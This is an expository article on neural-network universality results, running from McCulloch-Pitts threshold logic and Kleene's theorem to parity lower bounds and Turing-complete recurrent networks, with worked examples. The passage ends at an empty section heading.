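# Universality results for neural networks, from McCulloch-Pitts logic gates to Turing-complete recurrent networks

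## What it means for a network to be universal

A universality result for neural networks is a theorem about what networks of some kind can compute in principle. To prove one, a mathematician chooses a type of network and a class of functions or machines, then shows that for each member of the class, some network of that type does the same job. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts gave the earliest example in 1943, with logic gates made of idealized neurons. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag gave the best known one in the early 1990s, with a network of fixed size that can run any computer program. Both results concern what a network could do with suitable connections, not how it would acquire them.

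### Networks and machines

The simplest unit is the threshold neuron. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection carrying it, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A unit's output at a given step is called its activation, and in many networks it can be a fraction. The 1990s results use units that apply the saturated-linear function, which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns lower values into 0, and turns higher values into 1, so a sum of 0.37 stays 0.37 and a sum of 5 becomes 1.

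In a feedforward network signals travel one way, from inputs to outputs, as when a network takes the pixels of a scanned digit and outputs a guess at which digit it is. A recurrent network feeds its activations at one step into the next step, so it keeps a memory of past inputs; while reading a formula from left to right, it can keep track of whether a bracket is still open. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, write the whole behaviour of such a network in one line:

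x(t+1) = σ(A·x(t) + b·u(t) + c)

Here x(t) is the list of all activations at step t, u(t) is the input symbol arriving at that step, A and b hold the weights, c holds a constant for each unit, and σ is the saturated-linear function. The weights stay fixed while the activations change from step to step.

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. A table gives its next state for every pair of current state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in a designated accepting state. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives the example of an automaton that accepts one *a* followed by any number of *b*s. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize.

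Not every set is regular. No finite automaton can accept exactly the strings in which some number of *a*s is followed by the same number of *b*s, because it would have to store how many *a*s it had read, and that number can exceed any fixed number of states. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along. It can recognize these strings by crossing off one *a* and one *b* on each pass until nothing remains or something fails to match. Its control unit is still finite, so all of the added power comes from the tape. A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough time and memory. By the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, such a system can carry out any algorithm.

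### "There exist weights"

Universality results have the same logical form: for every function in the class, there exist weights such that, for every input, the network with those weights outputs the right value. In Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 theorem, the class contains every computable function on the whole numbers, including functions that are undefined for some inputs because the program never halts. For each such function there is a recurrent network that, given the number n, eventually outputs a run of 1s whose length is the function's value at n plus one. If the function has no value at n, the output stays at 0 forever. Siegelmann and Sontag state at the outset that they are ignoring training and practicality. Their proof shows how to build the network by compiling a program into weights, without using any data.

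The order of the quantifiers in a universality claim determines whether one network must work for every function and input length, or whether each can have its own. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) recall in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a large enough feedforward network can compute any Boolean function, which maps a string of n bits to a single bit, though in a naive construction the network's size grows exponentially with n. This result provides a separate network for each function and each input length, and a network built for ten bits has no input for an eleventh. A recurrent network handles every length with the same weights, but the 1991 theorem, read literally, still provides a different network for each function.

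A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. Applying the theorem to a universal machine gives a single network, with one set of weights, that runs any program it receives. In 1991, Siegelmann and Sontag put the size of this network at no more than 100,000 units, and in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) they reduced that bound to 1,058.

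Calling a particular network Turing complete should mean that, with its weights fixed, it can emulate any given Turing machine exactly if its memory starts in the right state. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the term this way in *Neural Computers*. The difference between a network that does one job and a universal one also appears in trained systems. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained some networks for a single job, such as adding binary numbers, and others to execute whatever program is given to them on a grid. Someone still has to find the program for a universal network, just as someone has to find the weights for a network that does one job.

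Universal approximation is a different property. For any continuous function of a fixed number of variables on a bounded domain, and any margin of error, a universal approximation theorem guarantees that some feedforward network approximates the function within that margin. Since the theorem involves neither memory nor inputs of growing length, it does not by itself yield a machine that can run programs.

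### Why nobody owns a Turing-complete computer

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory holds roughly 130 billion bits. Those bits can be set in only finitely many ways, so the laptop is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. So is any neural network running on real hardware. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, observe that every recurrent language model in use is finite-state, because computers store activations with finite precision (a limited number of bits). They add that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of units. A thousand threshold neurons have 2^1000 joint settings, a number with 302 digits.

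One reason to use the idealization is that the finite description, though correct, is useless. Nobody could write down the transition table of a laptop, but the schoolbook method for multiplication fits on a page, however long the numbers are. If the machine runs out of memory, its owner can add more without changing the program. The Turing machine models this situation, and it lets an engineer tell a shortage of memory from a faulty procedure. The idealization also has consequences that don't appear in a finite model. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can decide, for every network of their type, whether a given neuron will ever reach the value 1, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

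Assuming unlimited memory is less realistic for some systems than for others. A laptop's memory can be extended by adding a chip, but the 1990s networks store their unlimited memory in the digits of a few activations, so extending it means doing all the arithmetic on those activations at higher precision.

### Existing, being learnable, and lasting

A universality theorem covers only expressivity, which is easily confused with learnability and length generalization. Expressivity concerns which functions a kind of network can compute for some choice of weights. Learnability concerns whether a training procedure finds suitable weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. Length generalization means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training.

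Parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, shows how the three differ. A finite automaton needs only two states to compute it, switching state on every 1 and staying in the same state on every 0. Recurrent networks can imitate finite automata, so they are expressive enough to compute parity. Whether a transformer can do so depends on its design. In this type of network, which current language models use, each position draws on others through attention. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for all lengths and that two layers can be enough.

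Transformers can fail to learn a function even when they can represent it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) treats parity as the standard example. Flipping any single bit of the input flips parity's output, and the paper proves that the weights for functions with this kind of sensitivity fill a region of zero volume in the space of all weights, so randomly initialized weights almost surely fall outside it. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in the paper's experiments the bias against sensitive functions persisted after training.

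Recurrent networks do learn parity, and the third property matters here. A tree-shaped automaton with a separate state for every string of up to ten bits, 2,047 states in all, can store the right answer for each of those strings, but it has no state for a string of eleven. Its outputs on the shorter strings match those of the two-state automaton, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether a network has learned a table of answers or a procedure. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted automata from a recurrent network at successive points in its training on strings of up to ten bits. They first found such a tree, and later a small automaton, after the tree's states had merged. In their tests on parity, the error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 bits, although nothing in the training objective rewarded this.

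### Four assumptions to check

Universality theorems depend on their assumptions more than most theorems do. Cotterell and colleagues explain that recurrent networks recognize only regular languages when they have finite precision and run in real time, meaning a constant number of steps per input symbol, but become Turing complete when both restrictions are lifted. Papazov and colleagues object that the assumptions behind earlier proofs, such as unlimited precision, hinder training.

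Changing the precision of a network's numbers can increase or reduce what it can compute. With exact fractions as weights, the 1990s networks match Turing machines, but with threshold neurons instead, they match only finite automata. With arbitrary real numbers as weights, they can even compute functions that no Turing machine can, as Siegelmann and Sontag note. Precision can also stay finite but grow without bound with the size of the computation. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal in which the number of bits needs to grow only like the logarithm of n + T, where n is the length of the input and T is the number of steps to simulate.

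The networks also differ in how long they can run. The 1990s networks may keep computing for any length of time after the input ends. The 1992 version needs only about 4T steps to simulate T steps of a Turing machine, plus a number proportional to the length of the input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of rounds of computation per output symbol. It gets more time only by producing a chain of thought, intermediate text that it writes before its answer and can read back.

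Turing completeness also requires unlimited memory. This memory may be in the digits of the activations or in neurons added during the computation. In a transformer, it is in the context window, the text the model can read at once. It may also be storage outside the network, such as a tape or grid, which Papazov and colleagues use to keep precision finite. A proof for a network with one kind of memory does not carry over to a network with another.

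The assumption readers most often skip is how the input is encoded. The 1991 theorem encodes the number 1,000 as a thousand 1s in a row, whereas binary notation would need ten digits. The 1992 paper takes binary strings as input. It also has a variant that stores the whole input in the starting activation of a single unit, so reading the input takes no time, but storing a longer input takes more digits. For transformers, the problem is how to encode each symbol's position. An early construction for parity labels position i in a string of length n with the fraction i/n. Kozachinskiy and colleagues object that this label depends on the length of the whole string, which most positions have no access to when a model processes text from left to right. An encoding can also perform the whole computation itself. If it is allowed to mark each string as odd or even, a single threshold neuron can output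 the parity by copying the mark.

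## How McCulloch and Pitts built logic from threshold neurons

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist who wanted to explain how brain cells let people reason and know numbers. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces this plan to the 1920s, when McCulloch imagined a smallest possible mental event, the "psychon", which either happened or did not. Around 1929 he realized that neurons behave this way, since each sends a full impulse or none. An impulse could then represent a true statement and silence a false one, and the connections between neurons could implement "and", "or" and "not".

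McCulloch needed help to turn this into mathematics. After moving to Chicago in 1941, he met Walter Pitts (1923–1969), a self-taught logician of about eighteen who attended university classes without enrolling. Pitts belonged to the group around Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who modelled nerve fibres with differential equations, and had already asked how to construct a network of these model fibres with a prescribed pattern of activity. In *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2004) thinks that the use of logic probably came from McCulloch, but McCulloch himself said that Pitts did the difficult technical work. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) set out to calculate what any given network will do, and to find a network that behaves in a specified way whenever one exists.

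### Five assumptions about neurons

The paper makes five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. To fire, it needs a fixed number of active excitatory connections within a very short period. This number does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the connections lie.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, the junction between two neurons.
4. A single active inhibitory connection prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
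5. The structure of the network does not change with time.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that every signal takes exactly one time step to pass from neuron to neuron, so the state of the network at each step follows from its inputs and its state one step earlier. This let them describe single impulses with logic, whereas Rashevsky's group had described the frequencies of impulses with differential equations.

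McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons do not fit this picture. Just after firing, a neuron cannot fire again. Its excitability then returns, sometimes rises above normal, and falls again. Learning also changes the connections between neurons. Piccinini writes that they admitted their assumption about inhibition was false, but in the paper they say only that experiments had not yet settled whether inhibition is absolute. They defended their assumptions with a set of theorems, arguing that if one assumption changes, some other network still gives the same results, though perhaps at a later step.

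McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks using either of two kinds of inhibition can reproduce the other. Absolute inhibition blocks a neuron outright, while relative inhibition only raises its threshold. A neuron with threshold 1 might have two excitatory inputs, *a* and *b*, and an inhibitory input *c* that raises the threshold by one. Either *a* or *b* is enough to make it fire when *c* is silent, but both are needed when *c* is active. No single neuron with absolute inhibition can do this, because an active *c* would always silence it. Three such neurons can, though the result arrives one step later. One fires for *a* or *b* unless *c* is active, another fires for *a* and *b* together, and a third fires if either of those two did. Reproducing absolute inhibition with relative inhibition is easier, because the inhibitory input only needs enough connections to outweigh any possible excitation,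 which in modern terms is a large negative weight.

The corresponding argument for learning, that a fixed network can imitate one whose connections change, needs loops.

### Four building blocks

McCulloch and Pitts build everything from four small networks. In the modern notation of weights and thresholds, each is a single neuron with one or two inputs:

| Element | Weights | Threshold | Fires at step t if, at step t−1, |
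|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 1 | *a* fired |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | *a* or *b* fired, or both |
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | *a* and *b* both fired |
| AND-NOT | 1, −1 | 1 | *a* fired and *b* did not |

The original diagrams show connections instead of weights. As Piccinini explains, every neuron in them needs two excitatory signals and no inhibitory signal to fire, so an input that must be able to fire a neuron on its own connects to it twice.

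Engineers now call such elements logic gates. John von Neumann used the technique in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar therefore treat McCulloch and Pitts's paper as the common origin of digital computers and neural networks.

### From network to formula and back

Theorem I solves the first of the two problems for networks without loops. A neuron that is not an input fires if, one step earlier, none of its inhibitory inputs fired and enough of its excitatory inputs did to reach its threshold. This condition is a statement about the neurons that feed it, and one can replace each of those that is not an input with its own condition, working backwards. Because the network has no loops, the process ends at the input neurons.

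The remaining formula describes the inputs at fixed earlier steps, such as "*a* fired two steps ago and *b* did not fire three steps ago". McCulloch and Pitts call this a temporal propositional expression. It is built from statements that a given input fires, using four operations that match the four building blocks: shifting a statement one step into the past, OR, AND and AND-NOT. The formula never goes back further than the longest path through the network, so earlier inputs cannot affect the output.

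Theorem II is the converse, that every formula of this kind can be realized by a loop-free network. The construction works from the innermost brackets outwards, adding one block per operation. If one half of an AND produces its answer after two steps and the other half after five, the builder must put three delay neurons on the shorter branch so that the signals arrive together. The finished network therefore gives the right answer a fixed number of steps late, as the theorem allows. It is one of indefinitely many networks that realize the same formula.

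The four operations do not include a plain NOT, so they cover only part of ordinary logic. Theorem III applies to formulas that combine time-delayed inputs using NOT, AND, OR, "if … then" and "if and only if". A loop-free network can compute such a formula if and only if the formula is false when all its inputs are false.

For one direction of the proof, each of the four building blocks stays silent when its inputs are silent, so anything assembled from them does too. For the other direction, we rewrite the formula as an OR of ANDs, with one AND-term for each line of its truth table that comes out true. The line where every input is false is not among them, so every term contains at least one input without a NOT. We can then group each term's negated inputs into a single AND-NOT. For instance, "*a* and *b* and not *c* and not *d*" becomes "(*a* AND *b*) AND-NOT (*c* OR *d*)", which uses only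 permitted operations.

A plain NOT fails the condition, because "not *a*" must be true when *a* is silent. A neuron that receives no signals cannot fire, since its weighted sum is 0 and the paper requires every threshold to be greater than 0. Adding an input neuron that fires at every step solves this. With a weight of 1 on that neuron, a weight of −1 on *a* and a threshold of 1, the receiving neuron fires exactly when *a* is silent. "If *a* then *c*" also needs the extra neuron, because it is true when *a* and *c* are both false. With this addition, loop-free networks can compute every Boolean function.

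Modern networks supply the constant signal through the bias, a number added to each unit's weighted sum. In 1985 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the bias as the weight from a unit that is always on. Allowing thresholds of 0 or less has the same effect. For example, a single neuron with weight −1 and threshold 0 computes NOT.

### Feeling heat from brief cold

McCulloch and Pitts illustrate the method with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and then goes away produces a sensation of heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold. Write H and C for the receptors for heat and cold, and suppose for simplicity that "longer" means two steps. The requirements are then:

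feel heat(t) = H(t−1) OR (C(t−3) AND NOT C(t−2))

feel cold(t) = C(t−2) AND C(t−1)

Both formulas are false when the receptors have been silent, so Theorem III guarantees that a network exists for them. The network has six neurons, two of them intermediate. Neuron D is a delay and fires one step after C. Neuron E is excited by D and inhibited by C, so it fires if C was active two steps ago and inactive one step ago, meaning the cold has just stopped. An OR of H and E gives the sensation of heat, and an AND of D and C gives the sensation of cold.

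Following the signals step by step shows the illusion. In this table each row gives a neuron's output at steps 0 to 4, while H stays silent throughout:

| Neuron | Cold at step 0 only | Cold at steps 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C (cold receptor) | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| D (delay) | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 |
| E (cold has just stopped) | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Feel heat | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
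| Feel cold | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

A one-step touch produces heat and no cold, as intended. A two-step touch produces cold at step 2, but also heat at step 4. The formula depends only on whether the cold has just stopped, so every period of cold is followed by a brief sensation of heat. In the paper's description, however, longer contact feels only cold. Adding "AND NOT C(t−4)" to the bracket fixes this by requiring that the cold has also just begun. The new formula is still false when no input fires, and the same method turns it into a slightly larger network.

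The theorems guarantee a network for whatever formula the designer writes, even if the formula doesn't quite express what the designer meant. They also cannot identify the actual network in a person's skin or brain. Piccinini stresses that McCulloch and Pitts offered their network only as a possible mechanism, and they themselves noted that different receptors and a different network could produce the same illusion.

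### XOR, and what Minsky and Papert proved

The function XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is false when both are 0, so Theorem III covers it, but no single threshold neuron can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The neuron must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. Their sum is therefore at least 2θ, which is greater than θ, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1, where XOR is false.

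Two layers of threshold neurons are enough to compute XOR. One neuron computes "*a* AND-NOT *b*", another computes "*b* AND-NOT *a*", and an OR neuron combines them. Another design uses two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output). The first fires if at least one input is 1, and the second fires only if both are. The output neuron gives them weights 1 and −1 and has threshold 1. This second design extends to parity on any number of bits, of which XOR is the two-bit case.

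In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about a machine that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. McCulloch and Pitts's construction had shown 26 years earlier that neural networks can compute XOR, but popular accounts often wrongly credit *Perceptrons* with proving that no neural network can. The book's perceptron has a layer of detectors, each of which may compute any Boolean function of the inputs it receives, and a single threshold neuron that weighs their outputs. The machine's order is the largest number of inputs that any one detector receives. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, the parity theorem is that parity on n bits requires order n, which means that at least one detector must receive every input.

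The proof expresses the weighted sum at the output neuron as a polynomial. Suppose that no detector receives more than k inputs. Each detector's output is then a sum of products of at most k input bits, so the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the input bits. Since parity does not depend on the order of the inputs, averaging this polynomial over all rearrangements of the inputs gives a machine that still computes parity. The averaged sum depends only on m, the number of inputs that are 1, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, below it again at m = 2, and so on up to m = n. A polynomial that crosses the same level n times has degree at least n, so k must be at least n.

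The theorem rules out computing parity with local detectors, however many there are. This mattered at the time because machines were easier to build when each unit had only a few connections. The theorem does not rule out computing parity with a hidden layer whose neurons receive all the inputs.

An online comment posted under Minsky's name says that almost all of the book concerns expressivity, so the later success of backpropagation, the standard training method, refutes none of its theorems. It also claims that extra layers let networks recognize more patterns only if the networks become exponentially larger. This is wrong for parity, since one extra layer reduces the number of neurons needed to about n. Connectedness, the question of whether a picture shows one object or several, supports Minsky's side better. According to the comment, the book shows that a perceptron cannot recognize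 such features unless one detector receives the whole picture or there are exponentially many smaller ones.

In a 1971 report, Minsky and Papert wrote that almost nothing was known about machines with a hidden layer of threshold neurons, and that they believed these machines could do little more than a perceptron of low order. Parity contradicts this conjecture. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in the essay *One AI or Many*, casting Minsky and himself as the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who survived. Their weapon was a book "purporting to prove" that neural nets could never provide models of the mind.

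### How many neurons parity needs

None of the three theorems limits the size of the network. The proof of Theorem III builds the network from an OR of ANDs, which becomes very large for parity, the function that is true when an odd number of inputs are 1. With 20 inputs, an AND-term that left one out would be true of two strings that differ only in that bit and so have opposite parity. Every term must therefore mention all 20 inputs, which makes it true of exactly one string. Half of the 1,048,576 possible strings have an odd number of 1s, so the formula needs 524,288 terms.

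Each term fits into one threshold neuron. McCulloch and Pitts observe that a single neuron can detect any complete pattern of firing and silence except total silence. The inputs that should fire have weight 1, the others have weight −1, and the threshold equals the number that should fire. Even so, the network has 524,289 neurons, including the final OR, and about 11 million connections.

A network that counts the 1s can be far smaller. It has 20 hidden neurons, each of which receives all 20 inputs with weight 1. Hidden neuron k has threshold k, so it fires if at least k inputs are 1. If m inputs are 1, exactly the first m hidden neurons fire. The output neuron has threshold 1 and gives the hidden neurons alternating weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. For m = 5, its sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it fires. For m = 6, the sum is 0, so it does not fire. With 21 neurons and 420 connections, this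 network computes the same function as the enormous one.

Rumelhart and colleagues found that networks could also learn this arrangement through training, at least for short strings. They trained networks on parity with two to eight bits. In their four-bit example, after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, the number of active hidden units equalled the number of 0s in the input, the reverse of the design above.

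This saving comes from threshold neurons' ability to add. AND and OR gates cannot count in one step, even with any number of inputs per gate, and a few extra layers don't solve the problem. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) reviews the classical results. Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in the 1980s that circuits of such gates with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity at polynomial size. Johan Håstad then showed that with d layers and n inputs, the size must grow at least like 2 to the power of a constant times n^(1/(d−1)). *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a version of the theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified. It holds even if each input length has its own circuit.

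The bound does not apply if the number of layers may grow with the input. A tree of XORs can combine the 20 bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one bit remains. This takes 19 XORs in five rounds, and a million bits would take 20 rounds. With three neurons for each XOR and four delay neurons to synchronize the branches, the 20-bit network has 61 neurons, each with at most two inputs. It has more neurons than the counting network but far fewer connections, and it takes ten steps instead of two to produce its answer.

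It is still not known in general whether fewer than n neurons in the first layer could be enough to compute parity. The strings of n bits can be treated as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. Each threshold neuron in the first layer cuts the cube with a flat surface called a hyperplane and fires for the corners on one side. The two ends of every edge have different parity. If no hyperplane cuts some edge, every first-layer neuron gives the same output at both ends, and so does the whole network. The first-layer hyperplanes of any threshold network for parity, however deep, must therefore cut every edge of the cube, as Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021) point out in *Slicing the hypercube is not easy*.

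If the first-layer weights are all non-negative, this takes at least n hyperplanes, so no network of this kind can use fewer hidden units than the counting network. Rumelhart and colleagues state that n hidden units are necessary for their design in general, but the known lower bounds for arbitrary weights are much weaker. *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025) proves the best one so far, which grows roughly like n^0.68. Mathematicians conjecture that the minimum number of hyperplanes is proportional to n.

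In *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026) showed that about 4n/5 hyperplanes can slice every edge of the n-dimensional hypercube, the first improvement to the upper bound in more than fifty years. They used a system in which language models write search programs. For 20 bits, 16 hyperplanes are enough, so the slicing argument alone cannot prove that parity needs more than 16 neurons in its first layer.

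Sixteen may not be enough, because hyperplanes that slice every edge separate neighbouring strings but can leave strings further apart on the same side of every hyperplane. With three bits, the four hyperplanes x₁ − x₂ = ±½ and x₂ − x₃ = ±½ cross every edge of the cube, but 000 and 111, which have different parities, lie on the same side of all four.

The known lower bounds on connections are closer to the n² + n that the counting network uses. Yehuda and Yehudayoff deduce that any two-layer threshold network for parity needs at least on the order of n^1.51 connections. They also cite a stronger result by Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks for networks whose weights are whole numbers with at most on the order of log n digits. These networks need at least on the order of n²/(log n)² connections, so none of them can improve much on the counting network.

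## How threshold networks with loops match finite automata

The output of a loop-free network can depend only on the recent past. Loops remove this limit.

The smallest loop is a neuron that excites itself. Suppose neuron M has a threshold of 1 and receives connections of weight 1 from an input N and from its own output. M stays silent until N fires, then fires at every later step because its own signal is enough to reach the threshold. M therefore represents the statement "N has fired at some time". McCulloch and Pitts noted that activity can keep reverberating around a circuit, so formulas for networks with loops can refer to past events "of an indefinite degree of remoteness". M's firing shows that N fired but not when, and they concluded that knowledge held in such circuits is "indefinite as to time".

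A neuron with threshold 2 that receives signals from N and from itself, and is already firing at the start, keeps firing only as long as N has fired at every step. A ring of seven neurons, each exciting the next, works as a clock in which each neuron fires every seventh step. By Theorem X of the 1943 paper, a network exists for every formula that combines the earlier loop-free formulas with "at some time so far", "at every time so far", and "the time leaves remainder m when divided by n".

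Theorem X gives only a sufficient condition. McCulloch and Pitts also tried to characterize exactly what networks with loops can do, but admitted that for lack of space they had argued "very sketchily". Stephen Kleene took up the problem for the RAND Corporation in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). He found this part of their paper obscure. He built a small network whose output depends on two neurons both firing at the start, whereas the 1943 formula, as he understood it, allowed for only one. This apparent counterexample discouraged him from deciphering the rest, so he worked out his own theory.

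Kleene also asked why indefinite memory matters, given that every animal and machine has a finite life. A chain of delay neurons can hold a signal for as many steps as the chain has neurons. At half a millisecond per step, holding one signal for fifty years takes more than a trillion neurons, over ten times as many as a human brain has. Kleene imagines Solomon Grundy, of the nursery rhyme, burning his hand on a stove on Monday. If Grundy's brain had only delay chains, one set of neurons would stop him from touching the stove on Tuesday and a partly different set would do so on Wednesday. Once he had lived longer than his longest chain could hold a signal, he would forget one day from the start of his life for every further day he lived.

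### Replacing learning with loops

McCulloch and Pitts dealt with learning in Theorem VII, which states that loops can replace alterable synapses. They considered a synapse that has no effect at first and becomes permanently effective once the neurons on both sides of it have fired together.

Suppose that food always triggers a response, and that a bell triggers it only after the bell and the food have occurred together at least once. In modern notation, two neurons with fixed weights are enough:

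memory fires if bell + food + 2·memory ≥ 2

response fires if bell + 2·food + memory ≥ 2

Before the bell has been paired with food, it contributes only 1 to the response neuron, which is too little to make it fire. When bell and food coincide, the memory neuron fires, and its connection to itself keeps it firing. From then on, input from the bell and the memory neuron together reaches the response neuron's threshold. The network behaves as if it had grown a new connection, although its weights have not changed.

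McCulloch and Pitts warned against reading the equivalence as a theory of how brains learn: "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took learning to be a lasting change that survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, whereas an impulse circling in a loop is lost as soon as it stops. They meant the theorem to show that alterable synapses do not enlarge the range of possible behaviour. It concerns only expressivity, since whoever wires the loops must know in advance which synapses can change and what would change them. Kleene made the same point more simply by counting the changes as additional states. A neuron with r alterable synapses still has a finite number of states, 2^(r+1), because it is either firing or silent and each synapse is either effective or not.

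### What the 1943 paper claimed about Turing machines

In a single paragraph, McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a network with a tape, and the means to read it and act on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They added that a network with loops but no tape can compute only some of those numbers, and no others. Readers sometimes credit them with a proof that neural networks are Turing complete, but they called their claims "easily shown" and left out the proof.

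Both assertions are correct. The control unit of a Turing machine is a finite automaton, so the claim about tapes follows once a network with loops is shown to be able to simulate any finite automaton. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) traces that result to McCulloch and Pitts, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) credits Kleene as well. The 1943 paper certainly contains the idea, but Kleene gave the first clear proof.

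### Kleene's theorem

Kleene's memorandum reached a wider public in 1956, in the collection *Automata Studies*. It defines an event as any property of the inputs up to the present, such as "N has fired exactly twice". Some events concern only a fixed number of recent steps. Kleene called an event regular if one can build it from such fixed-length events with three operations:

- either E or F has occurred;
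- F has occurred, and E immediately after it;
- F has occurred, and after it any number of repetitions of E, possibly none.

He asked readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular", but the word stayed, and regular languages take their name from it. So did the star he used for repetition, which programmers still type in search patterns. Parity was one of his examples. In today's notation, where a star means "repeat the preceding item any number of times" and a bar means "or", the strings with an odd number of 1s are

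0\*1(0|10\*1)\*

This describes any number of 0s, then a 1, then any number of blocks, each either a single 0 or a pair of 1s with only 0s between them.

Kleene proved two theorems. One is that for every regular event, there is a threshold network that recognizes it, with a neuron that fires two steps after the event ends. The proof constructs a network for each of the three operations that build regular events. The network for "E or F" merges the output neurons of the networks for E and F. For "F, then E", the output of F's network becomes an additional input that E's network requires at its start. For repetition, a loop also connects the output of E's network to its own start, so that each completed E permits another. The two-step delay causes a problem when E is a single symbol, because the next repetition ends before the network has registered the previous one. Kleene solved this by regrouping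 the repetitions into longer units.

The converse theorem states that the input sequences that bring a finite automaton to a given state form a regular event. The proof is by induction on the number of states. Any route from a state *a* back to *a* splits at its visits to *a* into stretches that avoid *a* in between. Those stretches use one state fewer, so by the induction hypothesis a regular expression describes them, and the whole route is a repetition of such stretches. Routes between two different states split in a similar way.

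Together, the theorems show that networks of threshold neurons can produce any behaviour that any other finite digital machine can, provided the network starts in a specified state. Kleene illustrated what can go wrong without that condition by imagining robots ordered for the "Tuvian Navy". They were designed to abandon ship if land was in sight and they had not smelled a rat for three hours. In the harbour, they all jumped overboard three moments after their batteries were connected, because their networks could not distinguish three hours without a rat from having just been switched on.

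### One neuron for each state and symbol

One half of the equivalence is that every threshold network with loops can be matched by a finite automaton. Each of the network's N neurons outputs 0 or 1, so the network has at most 2^N joint states. The current joint state and the next input determine the joint state that follows, and listing these transitions gives the table of a finite automaton that behaves exactly like the network. McCulloch and Pitts had noticed that the current state is enough for prediction, and they reassured psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary".

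To build a network from a finite automaton, Kleene first converts the automaton into a regular expression, which can be far more complicated than the automaton itself. Marvin Minsky gave a shorter construction in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, and Cotterell and colleagues present it with explicit weights. The network has one neuron for every pair of a state and an input symbol. When the automaton has just entered state q by reading symbol y, only the neuron (q, y) fires.

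Each neuron (q, y) has threshold 2. It receives a signal of weight 1 from the input line for y and from every neuron whose state leads to q when the automaton reads y. It therefore fires only if y arrives while the automaton is in one of those states. Because the table gives exactly one next state, exactly one neuron reaches its threshold. The parity automaton needs four neurons. If the network is in an "even" state and a 1 arrives, only the neuron (odd, 1) gets both signals.

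Siegelmann proved that the construction also works with almost any activation function in place of the threshold, provided that the function approaches one limit for very large inputs and a different limit for very negative ones. Three such units can replace each of Minsky's neurons, so 3sm units are enough to simulate an automaton with s states and m symbols.

Cotterell and colleagues extend the equivalence to language models, which assign a probability to each possible next symbol. A recurrent network of threshold neurons can reproduce any probabilistic automaton in which the current state and symbol determine the next state. If the same symbol can lead at random to different states, the network may be unable to reproduce the automaton. For example, a machine might write an *a* and enter one of two modes with equal probability. In the first mode, it writes *b* 90% of the time and otherwise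 writes *c* and stops. In the second, it writes *b* only 10% of the time. Every further *b* makes the first mode more likely, so the chance that *c* comes next falls from 50% to 18% after one *b* and about 11% after two, and it approaches 10% without ever reaching it. An exact predictor therefore needs infinitely many different probabilities, but a network of N neurons has only 2^N joint states and can produce at most 2^N different probabilities for *c*.

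### Running parity with two neurons

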